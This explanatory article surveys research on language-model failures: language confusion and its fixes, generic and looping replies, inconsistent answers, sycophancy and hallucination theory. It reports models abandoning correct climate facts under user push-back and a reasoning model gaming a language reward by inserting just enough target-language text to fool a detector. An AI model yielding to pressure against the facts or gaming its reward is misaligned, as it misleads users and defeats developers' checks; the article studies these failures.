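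Greedy decoding helped Command R but did not solve the problem, so unlucky draws explain only part of it. When Marchisio and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of Command R's replies without stray English words rose from 86.5% to 97.2%, excluding replies with whole lines in the wrong language.

Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3-8B. They defined a confusion point slightly differently, as a step where the candidates for sampling include a token in a different language from the last one. The wrong-language token was the most probable one at 56.74% of these points, and greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. In their translation test, greedy decoding reduced the share of replies with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. The gain was presumably small because sampling seldom draws the wrong token when its probability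 is low, so most switches happen where its probability is high.

However, a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Suppose the candidates are an English token at 0.5 and two Korean ones at 0.3 and 0.2. Greedy decoding picks the English token. If the program masks that token by setting its probability to zero, the Korean tokens rise to 0.6 and 0.4 and the reply stays in Korean. This works because a program can usually recognize a token's script from its characters. Nothing in the characters of "1869" shows that it is the wrong year for Darwin's book, so masking by script doesn't work for false statements.

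Part of the reason the wrong token scores so high lies in how the model calculates scores. It represents both its current state and each token in the vocabulary as a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction:

score = length of state × length of token vector × cosine of the angle between them

A long vector can therefore give a token a high score even if its direction fits less well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from languages with less text. This gives Chinese an advantage over Hebrew, for instance. Vector length can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because both languages have many long vectors.

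### Masking the unwanted language

A program that masked every foreign token would also block "iPhone" and Python code. The Language Confusion Gate, which Zhang and colleagues built, tries to mask only when a switch would be wrong. It works in three steps:

1. Before use, a program sorts the vocabulary into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and all other scripts.
2. At each step of the reply, a small added network reads the model's internal state and predicts which groups may come next.
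3. If a token from a disallowed group could be drawn, the program masks that group.

The added network learns from the model's own most probable tokens, after a correction that divides each score by the length of the token's vector. The model itself doesn't change. As a precaution, the gate never masks symbols or the group of other scripts, and it always allows the script of the last word. It also does nothing if it would allow none of the model's leading candidates.

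With the gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. Translation quality stayed the same.

The gate blocks some legitimate foreign words. Zhang and colleagues collected translations in which human annotators had judged the model's use of English natural, and the gate would have allowed the English in 86.7% of them. In one set of sentences, 38% of the reference translations contained Latin letters, compared with 46% of Qwen3-8B's translations without the gate and 26% with it. In a programming test, the share of problems the model solved within ten attempts fell from 86.7% to 84.4% with the gate. The gate also can't stop a Spanish reply from drifting into English, because it works by script and both languages use the Latin alphabet.

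Ukarapol and colleagues use a gentler method, which adds a fixed amount to the score of every token in the desired script. A token in another script can still be chosen if its lead is large enough. With this method, 10.4% of Llama 3 8B's Korean summaries were in the wrong language, compared with 27.3% with an explicit instruction. The method has the same weakness with languages that share the Latin script. A second version applies only when the best token in the desired script and the best other token are close in probability. This makes the size of the added amount less critical, but it slowed the model from 1,146 to 838 tokens per second.

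### Training against confused replies

Developers can also retrain the model, most simply by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good replies. The loss function rewards the model for giving good replies a high probability but has no term for bad replies. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model only on the replies that people had preferred in a set of conversations, and the probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones. This is plausible because two replies to the same question share a topic, much of their vocabulary and a conversational style, and the model learns all of these.

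*Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with mixed languages, though in pretraining. As training went on, loss fell steadily in two families of models, both on pure Korean replies and on Korean replies with foreign words mixed in. Learning to predict good Korean evidently doesn't teach a model to reject mixed-language replies.

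Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), the method that Hong and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty. Each training example has a prompt, a good reply and a bad one. Let P be the model's average probability per token for a reply (the geometric mean). The odds of the reply are P / (1 − P), and r is the odds of the good reply divided by the odds of the bad one. The loss is then

loss = fine-tuning loss on the good reply + λ × log(1 + 1/r)

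where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If P is 0.6 for the good reply and 0.5 for the bad one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, so r is 1.5 and the logarithm is 0.51. If training lowers the bad reply to 0.2, r rises to 6 and the logarithm falls to 0.15. The model can now reduce its loss by making the bad reply less likely.

Lee and colleagues applied ORPO to about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a good reply in Korean and a bad one in English. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), another method that learns from pairs of replies. The table gives the share of replies from OLMo2-7B in which more than 90% of the sentences were essentially Korean:

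| Temperature | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2% | 99.7% | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.0% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 96.8% | 52.1% | 96.8% |

ORPO and plain fine-tuning both worked very well, which weakens the case that the penalty is necessary. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so making the Korean token more likely leaves less probability for the English one. A mixed reply can become more probable than before training and still be much less probable than a pure one. The penalty did widen this gap. Lee and colleagues measured a larger difference in loss between mixed and pure replies after ORPO than after either other method.

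Retraining can also damage a model's other abilities. Lee and colleagues saw no significant loss on a Korean knowledge test, but Zhang and colleagues found that ORPO lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 61.4% to 57.3%. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on four models and four languages. Choo, Lee and colleagues suggest that the damage likely occurs because a rejected reply may be mostly correct, and training on whole replies makes the correct parts less probable along with the error.

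Their own method, token-level policy optimization (TLPO), trains only at the confusion point. It takes the 16 most probable tokens there, checks which of them lead to the wrong language, and shifts probability from those to the others. These are the averages, with English words not counted as errors:

| Training | Replies without confusion | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% |
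| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% |

When Choo and colleagues counted all English as an error, TLPO raised the share of clean replies from 63.3% to 77.6%, but accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.2%. They attribute the loss to suppressing English, the language in which the models hold much of their knowledge.

Rewarding reasoning models for staying in one language can also lower their performance. Zhang and colleagues note that such a reward measurably did so in DeepSeek-R1. A model can also learn to earn the reward without staying in the target language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that reasoned largely in English and Chinese but included enough of the target language to pass the automatic language detector.

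### Switching off neurons

Nie and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3 8B. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and the researchers used a tool that translates the model's state after each layer into the tokens it would predict at that stage. In the early and middle layers, the predicted tokens were mostly English, even when the reply came out correctly in Arabic or Chinese. In correct replies, tokens of the desired language overtook the English ones in the last few layers, but this changeover failed at confusion points.

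Nie and colleagues then calculated how much each neuron, a small unit within a layer, raised the probability of the wrong token. Some of these neurons are also useful, so they repeated the calculation on a version of the model that had been fine-tuned on many languages and rarely switched languages. They selected the 100 neurons whose influence had dropped most in that version and set their output to zero in the original model.

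Across 14 languages, the edit raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%. It worked less well for Japanese, which reached 50%, and Korean, which reached 40%. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on a test of logical inference and from 98.4% to 98.2% on a test of recognizing sentiment. The method's main drawback is that it needs the multilingual version to find the neurons, and that version already gets about 98% of lines right, so the method is more useful as evidence of where the switch happens than as a practical repair.

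## Generic, repetitive and inconsistent replies

Grammatical replies in the right language can still be generic, repetitive or inconsistent. A generic reply would suit almost any message. A repetitive reply repeats the same words, sometimes until it reaches a length limit. Inconsistent replies contradict each other, as when a chatbot claims to be a lawyer and then a doctor. A chatbot that answers every question with "I don't know" is consistent but generic.

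### The first neural chatbots

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network on 62 million sentences from film subtitles to read one sentence and predict the next. The network could answer that a cat has four legs and that the sky is blue, but it answered that it was a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did. Vinyals and Le called this lack of consistency a common failure.

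The training data help explain this failure. The subtitles contain lines from many film characters but don't label who is speaking. Some characters are lawyers and some are doctors, so either answer is a plausible next line, and nothing in the training required two answers to fit the same person. Vinyals and Le also found that the replies were short and sometimes unsatisfying.

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) examined which replies such a network rated most probable. They trained one on 20 million pairs of lines from the same subtitle collection and had it produce a long list of candidate replies to each message. The table gives each reply's average log-probability per token, so the number closest to zero marks the most probable reply. Li and colleagues picked the specific replies by hand from further down the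 lists.

| Message | Highest-ranked reply | A more specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | I don't know. (−0.86) | I'm going home. (−1.09) |
| What is your name? | I don't know. (−0.91) | My name is Robert. (−1.55) |
| How old are you? | I don't know. (−0.79) | Twenty-five. (−1.64) |

For the question about age, the average probability per token works out to 0.45 for "I don't know" and 0.19 for "Twenty-five". The second-ranked reply to that question was "I'm fine".

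### Why the most probable reply is often generic

"I don't know" appears in 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitle data, which is a lot for one phrase, and it can follow almost any question. The probability of a specific reply is split among many wordings. Even if nearly everyone who is asked their age gives one, there are dozens of plausible ages and several ways to state each, so each wording gets a small share.

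Generic replies come partly from how a program chooses a reply. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 2% of replies to "How old are you?" and no other wording makes up more than 1%. Even if a network has learned these figures correctly, a program that always picks the most probable reply will say "I don't know" every time.

Li and colleagues blamed the use of likelihood as the objective, because it only considers how probable the reply is after the message. They proposed maximum mutual information, which also takes into account how common the reply is in general:

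score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

The first term is the usual score. The second lowers the score of replies that are common whatever the message, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply is after this message than after messages in general. They trained the network in the usual way and used the new score only to choose replies.

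Here is the calculation for "How old are you?" with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Reply | p(reply \| message) | p(reply) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 0.02 | 0.005 | −3.91 | −1.26 | 1.39 |
| I'm twenty-five. | 0.01 | 0.00005 | −4.61 | 0.35 | 5.30 |
| Five me twenty. | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | −13.82 | −3.45 | 6.91 |

"I don't know" scores highest without the penalty, but setting λ to 0.5 puts "I'm twenty-five" first, because that reply is 200 times as probable after this question as it is in general, compared with 4 times for "I don't know". In this example, any λ above about 0.15 ranks "I'm twenty-five" above "I don't know".

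The third row shows that the formula can favor ungrammatical replies. With λ = 1, it ranks "Five me twenty" first because almost nobody says it. Li and colleagues found ungrammatical replies in practice even with λ below 1, where they had expected the first term to rule them out. They responded by penalizing only the first few words, because the opening largely determines what follows and the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late in long sentences.

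They also tried a version that asks how well the reply predicts the message:

score = (1 − λ) log p(reply | message) + λ log p(message | reply)

Bayes' theorem makes the two formulas equivalent in principle. A listener can guess the question from the reply "I'm twenty-five" but not from "I don't know." The program needs a complete reply before it can calculate the second term, so it first lists candidate replies in the usual way and then reorders them. The candidates are mostly grammatical, which avoids the problem in the third row, but the method can't find a good reply that isn't on the list.

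Li and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of distinct word pairs in the replies by the total number of words. For a network trained on 23 million Twitter conversations, the ratio rose from 0.107 to 0.175 with the first formula and to 0.270 with the second. An older translation-based system had an even higher ratio, 0.351, but its replies matched human ones less closely, so more variety doesn't necessarily mean better replies.

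### Why replies loop

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, can also trap a model in a loop. People who use a phrase once often use it again, so a model learns that words already in the text are likely to return. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that each repetition of a phrase made the next repetition more probable. Greedy decoding does nothing to interrupt this feedback.

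Suppose a model has just written a five-token sentence and now assigns each token a probability of 0.8 of appearing again in the same order. Greedy decoding always repeats the sentence. Sampling repeats it with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the probabilities stay the same, sampling will repeat it three times in a row about 3.5% of the time.

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling to avoid both these loops and the absurd tokens that plain sampling occasionally draws. In their test, GPT-2 fell into a loop in about 74% of its continuations with greedy decoding and 0.4% with nucleus sampling, compared with 0.3% for human text. Nucleus sampling can still fail once a loop is well established. If it samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and the repeated token alone has 95%, it can only draw that token.

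Unlikelihood training tackles loops during training. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token) − α × sum of log(1 − p(c))

The sum covers every token c that has already appeared in the text and is not the correct next token, and α sets the weight. With α = 1, the penalty for such a token is 0.69 if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. ORPO uses the same principle.

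Welleck and colleagues also had the model write continuations during training and penalized the strings it repeated. With both penalties, the share of repeated four-token strings under greedy decoding fell from about 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text.

One popular explanation for loops is exposure bias. Vinyals and Le describe how the network predicts each token from the true preceding tokens during training, but from its own previous output when it replies to a user. The model has therefore never been trained to continue from its own mistakes, and one mistake may lead it into text unlike its training data, where it makes more.

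Exposure bias can't be the whole explanation for loops. A model that samples also builds on its own output, which contains more odd choices than the output of greedy decoding, yet it seldom loops. Welleck and colleagues also found too much repetition when the preceding text was written by people. About 63% of the model's top predictions repeated a recent token, compared with 49% of the tokens people wrote next. Exposure bias may still make a loop harder to leave, since ordinary text has few examples of what follows a sentence that has already appeared ten times.

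### What remains in current models

Loops now seem to be rare in commercial chatbots, but developers of open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, still warned about them in 2025. Alibaba told users of Qwen3 not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it could cause endless repetition. DeepSeek recommended a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for R1, partly for the same reason.

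Post-training has largely removed "I don't know" as an all-purpose reply, and the more common complaint now is that models guess when they should say they don't know. But specific replies can still be predictable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. A user who asks once gets a good metaphor but cannot tell that most other users would get the same one.

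### Word overlap and human ratings

Li and colleagues used BLEU, a score from machine translation, to check whether their system's replies had become better as well as more varied. BLEU measures how many of the words and short strings of words in a system's output also occur in a reference text written by a person, with a penalty for output that is too short. On the Twitter data, BLEU rose from 4.31 to 5.22 out of 100.

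Word overlap is a reasonable measure for translation, because good translations of a sentence tend to share many words, but good replies to a message may share none. If the message is again "How old are you?" and the reference reply is "I'm twenty-five", the sensible reply "Thirty next week" has no words in common with the reference, while the nonsensical reply "I'm fine" matches on half of its words. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by using several reference replies for each Twitter message, but no list can cover everything a person might reasonably say.

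*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested whether BLEU and similar automatic scores agree with human judgment. Volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was from 1 to 5, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation with BLEU was below 0.4 for Twitter conversations and close to zero for the Ubuntu support logs, which Britz also used. A researcher who chose between two chatbots by their BLEU scores could therefore easily have chosen the worse one.

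Researchers therefore came to rely more on human judges. Vinyals and Le had already asked four people to compare their network's answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, an older chatbot. The judges preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. They rated the two equal on 20 and disagreed on the other 23.

Asking raters which reply they prefer overall doesn't show why it is better. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google asked raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the user wrote. They added the second question because a chatbot can too easily pass the first. To show this, they built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of this program's replies sensible but none specific. DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft,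 gave sensible replies 62% of the time.

Neither question asks whether the reply is true.

### Different answers to the same question

Current chatbots are less prone to changing profession in the middle of a conversation. The system prompt can establish who the chatbot is supposed to be, and the model can read its own earlier replies. Neither of these helps if two people ask the same question in separate conversations, or if one person asks it on two different days. The answers can differ for several reasons, which need different tests:

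| Source of the difference | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeat the identical question in new conversations, with web search off. |
| Wording | Ask equivalent versions and compare them with repeats of one version. |
| Changed search results | Ask with web search on, before and after a relevant page appears. |
| Deference to the user | Object to a correct answer without giving any evidence. |

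Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests whether models answer easy questions consistently, such as school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, explains that the exam repeats each question and gives a model credit only if every answer is correct. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met this standard on 92.4% of the families of easy questions. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. So the best models can solve nearly all of these problems, but they sometimes get them wrong when asked again.

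The gap is large partly because small risks add up. If a model has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting it right ten times in a row is about 90%.

Overall test scores can hide this variation. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times on questions about Scrum, a method of organizing software projects. The total score varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points between runs. That stability is useful for ranking models, but a model could answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly in two runs and miss a different 20 each time. Answers that stay the same across runs can also be wrong, as the study cautions.

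Rewording a question can affect whether a chatbot answers correctly more than the randomness in its replies does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave four fairly small or older models about 400 questions on facts, common misconceptions and mathematics. Each question came in seven equivalent wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings were more likely to be one right and one wrong than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on the questions about misconceptions, this happened 17.2% of the time with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. This is a much milder form of the weakness that produced the lawyer and the doctor.

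Asking a question five times in different wordings was 1.1 to 9.7 points more likely to produce at least one correct answer than asking it five times in the same wording, but 0.5 to 11.3 points less likely to produce a correct answer every time. Rephrasing a question is therefore a useful way to check an answer, and disagreement between attempts can help to detect errors.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness but not all of it. In the same study, repeated greedy runs with the same wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. One cause is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, and a tiny difference can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks.

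Answers also vary more for some kinds of question than for others. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had a DeepSeek model answer 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times and measured how similar the answers were. Answers to factual questions, such as where the paper was published, had an average similarity of 0.921 out of 1, while answers that had to explain or justify something averaged 0.551. Low similarity isn't necessarily a fault, since two good explanations can emphasize different points, but two different publication references can't normally both be right.

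### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots as the public uses them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, then examined the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the answers on five criteria, including consistency, which the charity defines as giving materially the same answer over time and to different wordings of a question.

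Full Fact found that many answers were accurate and reliable, and that no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. It also found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other recurring problems were that some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

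A daily test like this shows what users experience, but it can't easily show why an answer changed. Between Sunday and Monday, the model may have sampled different tokens, the search engine may have returned different pages, or the company may have updated the model. To separate these causes, a tester would have to ask the same question several times on the same day and record which pages the chatbot used.

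In another analysis, Full Fact came closer to isolating the effect of new sources. Its staff asked chatbots about false stories circulating online, published a fact check, and then asked again. Grok and one Gemini model later used the fact checks to correctly identify some pictures of Earth as AI-generated. Two other Gemini models kept giving incorrect information. One chatbot had supported a false answer with links to fake news articles.

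The chatbots that changed their answers were the ones that improved, so consistency isn't always good. If a benefit rate rises in April, a chatbot should give a different answer in May. This is why Full Fact scores timeliness as well as consistency. A changed answer is a fault only when no change in the facts or available evidence justifies it.

### Giving way to the user

A chatbot can also change its answer because the user disagrees with it. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. UNESCO and University College London measured it in a report on climate information presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The whole study covered up to 33 models, nine sets of climate and environmental data, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*).

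Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a test of sycophancy in 15 models. The researchers challenged the models' correct answers in stages, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting invented evidence. Every model gave way, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had claimed any expertise or offered any evidence. That figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all the correct ones. For example, if a model started with 90 correct answers out of 100 and lost 33 of them, it would lose about 26 at the first objection and keep 57 through all the stages.

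Reports of the study differ on how many models confirmed false claims. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that after repeated prompting every model confirmed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. According to Global Issues, every model yielded to pressure, but only some endorsed false claims of that kind. The difference matters because a model that becomes vague misleads the user less than one that agrees with the user's mistake.

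The models could state the facts. The best ones answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. Scores also varied with the language of the question. Global Issues gives averages of 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Some people who ask in Swahili will therefore get a wrong answer where an English speaker would get a right one, even if they put no pressure on the model.

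Post-training is a likely cause of sycophancy. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, preference alignment teaches a model to agree. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. The company attributed the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Training a model to reject every objection would be a poor solution because users are sometimes right. A chatbot that has given the wrong date for Darwin's book ought to accept a correction. The climate test challenged only correct answers, so a model that ignored every objection would have scored perfectly. A fuller test would also challenge wrong answers and count how often the model corrected them. A good model would respond differently to a quotation from a reliable source than to "I don't think that's right", which contains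 no new information.

Users can reduce the problem by checking an answer in a new conversation, where they ask the question again in neutral words, instead of objecting to the answer. Objecting shows the model which answer they would like to hear.

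## Fabricated facts and why learning from text produces them

A chatbot can state a falsehood without any pressure from the user. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). It stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing genomes. ChatGPT's main suggestion was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the chatbots replied that it didn't know.

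### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucinations are plausible statements that are false or unsupported. Whether a statement is true depends only on the world, but what counts as support for it depends on the conversation. If the user supplies a document, a faithful model keeps to its contents. Otherwise the support has to come from the training text, which people outside the model's developer can rarely search.

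A model asked to summarize a company report might add a sales figure that isn't in it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call this a closed-domain hallucination because the model was supposed to stay within a source. If the user asks for the figure without supplying a report and the model invents a number, the hallucination is open-domain. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why closed-domain hallucinations must happen, since a program that can check a summary against its source can discard the summaries that fail. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in closed-domain than in open-domain hallucinations for GPT-4.

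Some cases show where the definition is unclear:

| Case | False? | Unsupported? |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses a stranger's birthday and happens to be right. | No | Yes |
| The model names a minister who resigned after its training ended. | Yes | No |
| The user asks for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami" and gets 15 names. | Yes | Yes |
| The user asks for a detective story and gets an invented detective. | Not a claim | Not a claim |

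Accuracy tests count lucky guesses as successes. This hardly matters for birthdays, where a random guess is right once in 365 times, but random guesses on yes-or-no questions are right half the time. An outdated answer is false but not invented, and newer information can correct it. Kalai and Vempala use the example of elves to show that some questions have no true answer. A model should reject such questions, but it sees few examples of this in its training text, because writers seldom begin a list and then admit that they don't know what belongs on it. Fiction doesn't count as fabrication unless the model later presents an invented character, such as a detective, as a real person.

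In a lecture that Horokh and Rizzo (2026) recorded in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai defined a hallucination simply as false information that a language model outputs.

Researchers also disagree about the word "hallucination". A human hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the errors of language models are fundamentally different. Some prefer "confabulation", the medical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it more narrowly, for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that therefore change from one attempt to the next. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January as Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn. A misconception that a model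 repeats every time would not count. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt had defined as speech without concern for the truth. The term suits a base model, which learns only to predict text, better than a model that has also been trained with rewards for correct answers.

### From judging statements to generating them

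Kalai and Vempala gave the first mathematical version of the argument that learning from text leads to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to cover questions from users and the answer "I don't know". They assume that the training text contains no errors, so any falsehood the model produces must come from the learning itself.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" first considers a task that looks easier than writing, judging whether a given response is valid, and calls it Is-It-Valid. Half of the test responses are valid and are drawn according to their frequency in the training text. The other half are plausible errors chosen at random. A program that flips a coin misjudges 50% of the responses on average.

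This test works on any language model, because a model assigns a probability to every response. The tester only has to set a cutoff and count every response above it as "valid". A birthday in a fixed format has 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364.

A model that does badly on this test must also write errors if it is calibrated. Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper gives the minimum:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

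- err is the probability that the model's response is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid cases that the model misjudges.
- c is a prompt, such as a question about one person's birthday.
- |V_c| is the number of valid responses to that prompt, and max|V_c| is the largest such number for any prompt.
- |E_c| is the number of plausible wrong responses, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number for any prompt. The cutoff is 1 divided by this number.
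- δ is the miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the cutoff and the total probability of those same responses in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the test's makeup, which is half valid responses and half errors. A model can misjudge a response in two ways. One is to give a wrong date a probability above the cutoff. Each of the 364 wrong dates makes up 1/728 of the test cases about that person, because errors are half of the cases. But the model writes the misjudged date with a probability above 1/364, so the date adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test.

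The other way is to put a valid response below the cutoff. These responses are twice as common in the training text as in the test, because half of the test cases are errors. A calibrated model gives everything below the cutoff the same total probability as the training text does. The valid responses can't get much of it, because there are few of them and each has at most 1/364. The rest must go to wrong dates.

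Suppose a model has never seen Ana Ruiz's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date is then just below the cutoff, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It misjudges all of the valid cases in the test and none of the errors, which makes 50% overall. Two responses would be valid, the right date and "I don't know". With δ = 0, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of

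2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 = 0.995

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.997.

In the theorem, a model is calibrated if its output matches the training text in the way that δ measures. This is slightly different from a chatbot's confidence matching its accuracy. If the training text nearly always gives a date after "Ana Ruiz was born on", a calibrated model must nearly always give one too. A chatbot that says "I don't know" about every stranger is badly calibrated in this sense, even though its uncertainty is appropriate.

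For a badly calibrated model, the theorem may give no useful minimum. Suppose one model always answers "3 July" when it hasn't seen a birthday and another always answers "I don't know". In both cases δ is close to 1, so the formula gives a minimum of about zero or less. But the first model is still wrong about 364 times in 365, while the second is never wrong. A model therefore has to be miscalibrated to avoid these errors, but miscalibration doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them.

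### Facts that appear only once

How often a base model must err depends on how many facts it has to guess. Kalai and colleagues consider "arbitrary facts", such as birthdays, which follow almost no rule, so knowing one hardly helps with another. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Since the training data contain nothing about Ana Ruiz's birthday, the results would be the same on average if someone drew the date at random after training, and a program trained before the draw could not judge the date better than a coin flip would.

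Developers can't count the facts that are missing from their data, but they can estimate how often such facts will come up. The method, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. This estimate is good because an example removed at random from the training data is new compared with the remaining examples only if it was a singleton, meaning that its fact occurred just once. The probability of this is the singleton rate.

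Kalai and Vempala illustrate the idea with a hypothetical post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of all such posts occur only once in the training data, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of the posts it writes about people's lunches.

The singleton bound applies this to questions and answers:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

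N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer in the singleton rate, but it is a valid response, so the second term has a 2 in it. The other symbols are the same as in Theorem 1. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99% rather than with certainty, because an unusual sample of training data can make the estimate misleading.

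Suppose that 20% of the training examples are singletons, each person has 364 wrong dates and calibration is perfect. With a million examples, the minimum is

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 13.8)/1,000 − 0 = 0.077

or about 8%. With a hundred million examples it is about 18%. This seems to suggest that more data cause more errors, but the singleton rate is 20% in both cases. What changes is the third term, which allows for bad luck in the sample, much like the margin of error in an opinion poll.

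Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in the training data and guesses at random when it has none, apart from saying "I don't know" as often as the text would. Its error rate has a maximum as well as a minimum:

| Training examples | Allowance for bad luck | Minimum error rate | Maximum for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | None | 24.1% |
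| 1,000,000 | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |

As the sample grows, the minimum rises and the maximum falls, and both approach 20%. More data make the prediction more precise without making the model worse.

More data can also lower the singleton rate by repeating facts that had occurred only once, but new text brings in new people and events. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of the items occurs exactly once, however large the collection. In that case, training on more text gives a model more facts in total, but it still has to guess at about the same rate when it writes about facts of this kind.

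The error rate is an average over prompts that resemble the training data, so it doesn't apply equally to every question. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in that data. The singleton rate for capitals is therefore zero, and the bound gives no minimum error rate for them.

### Why grammar is different

Every sentence is an example of grammar, whatever its content. Most long sentences appear only once in a corpus, but a model can still learn grammar very well from them.

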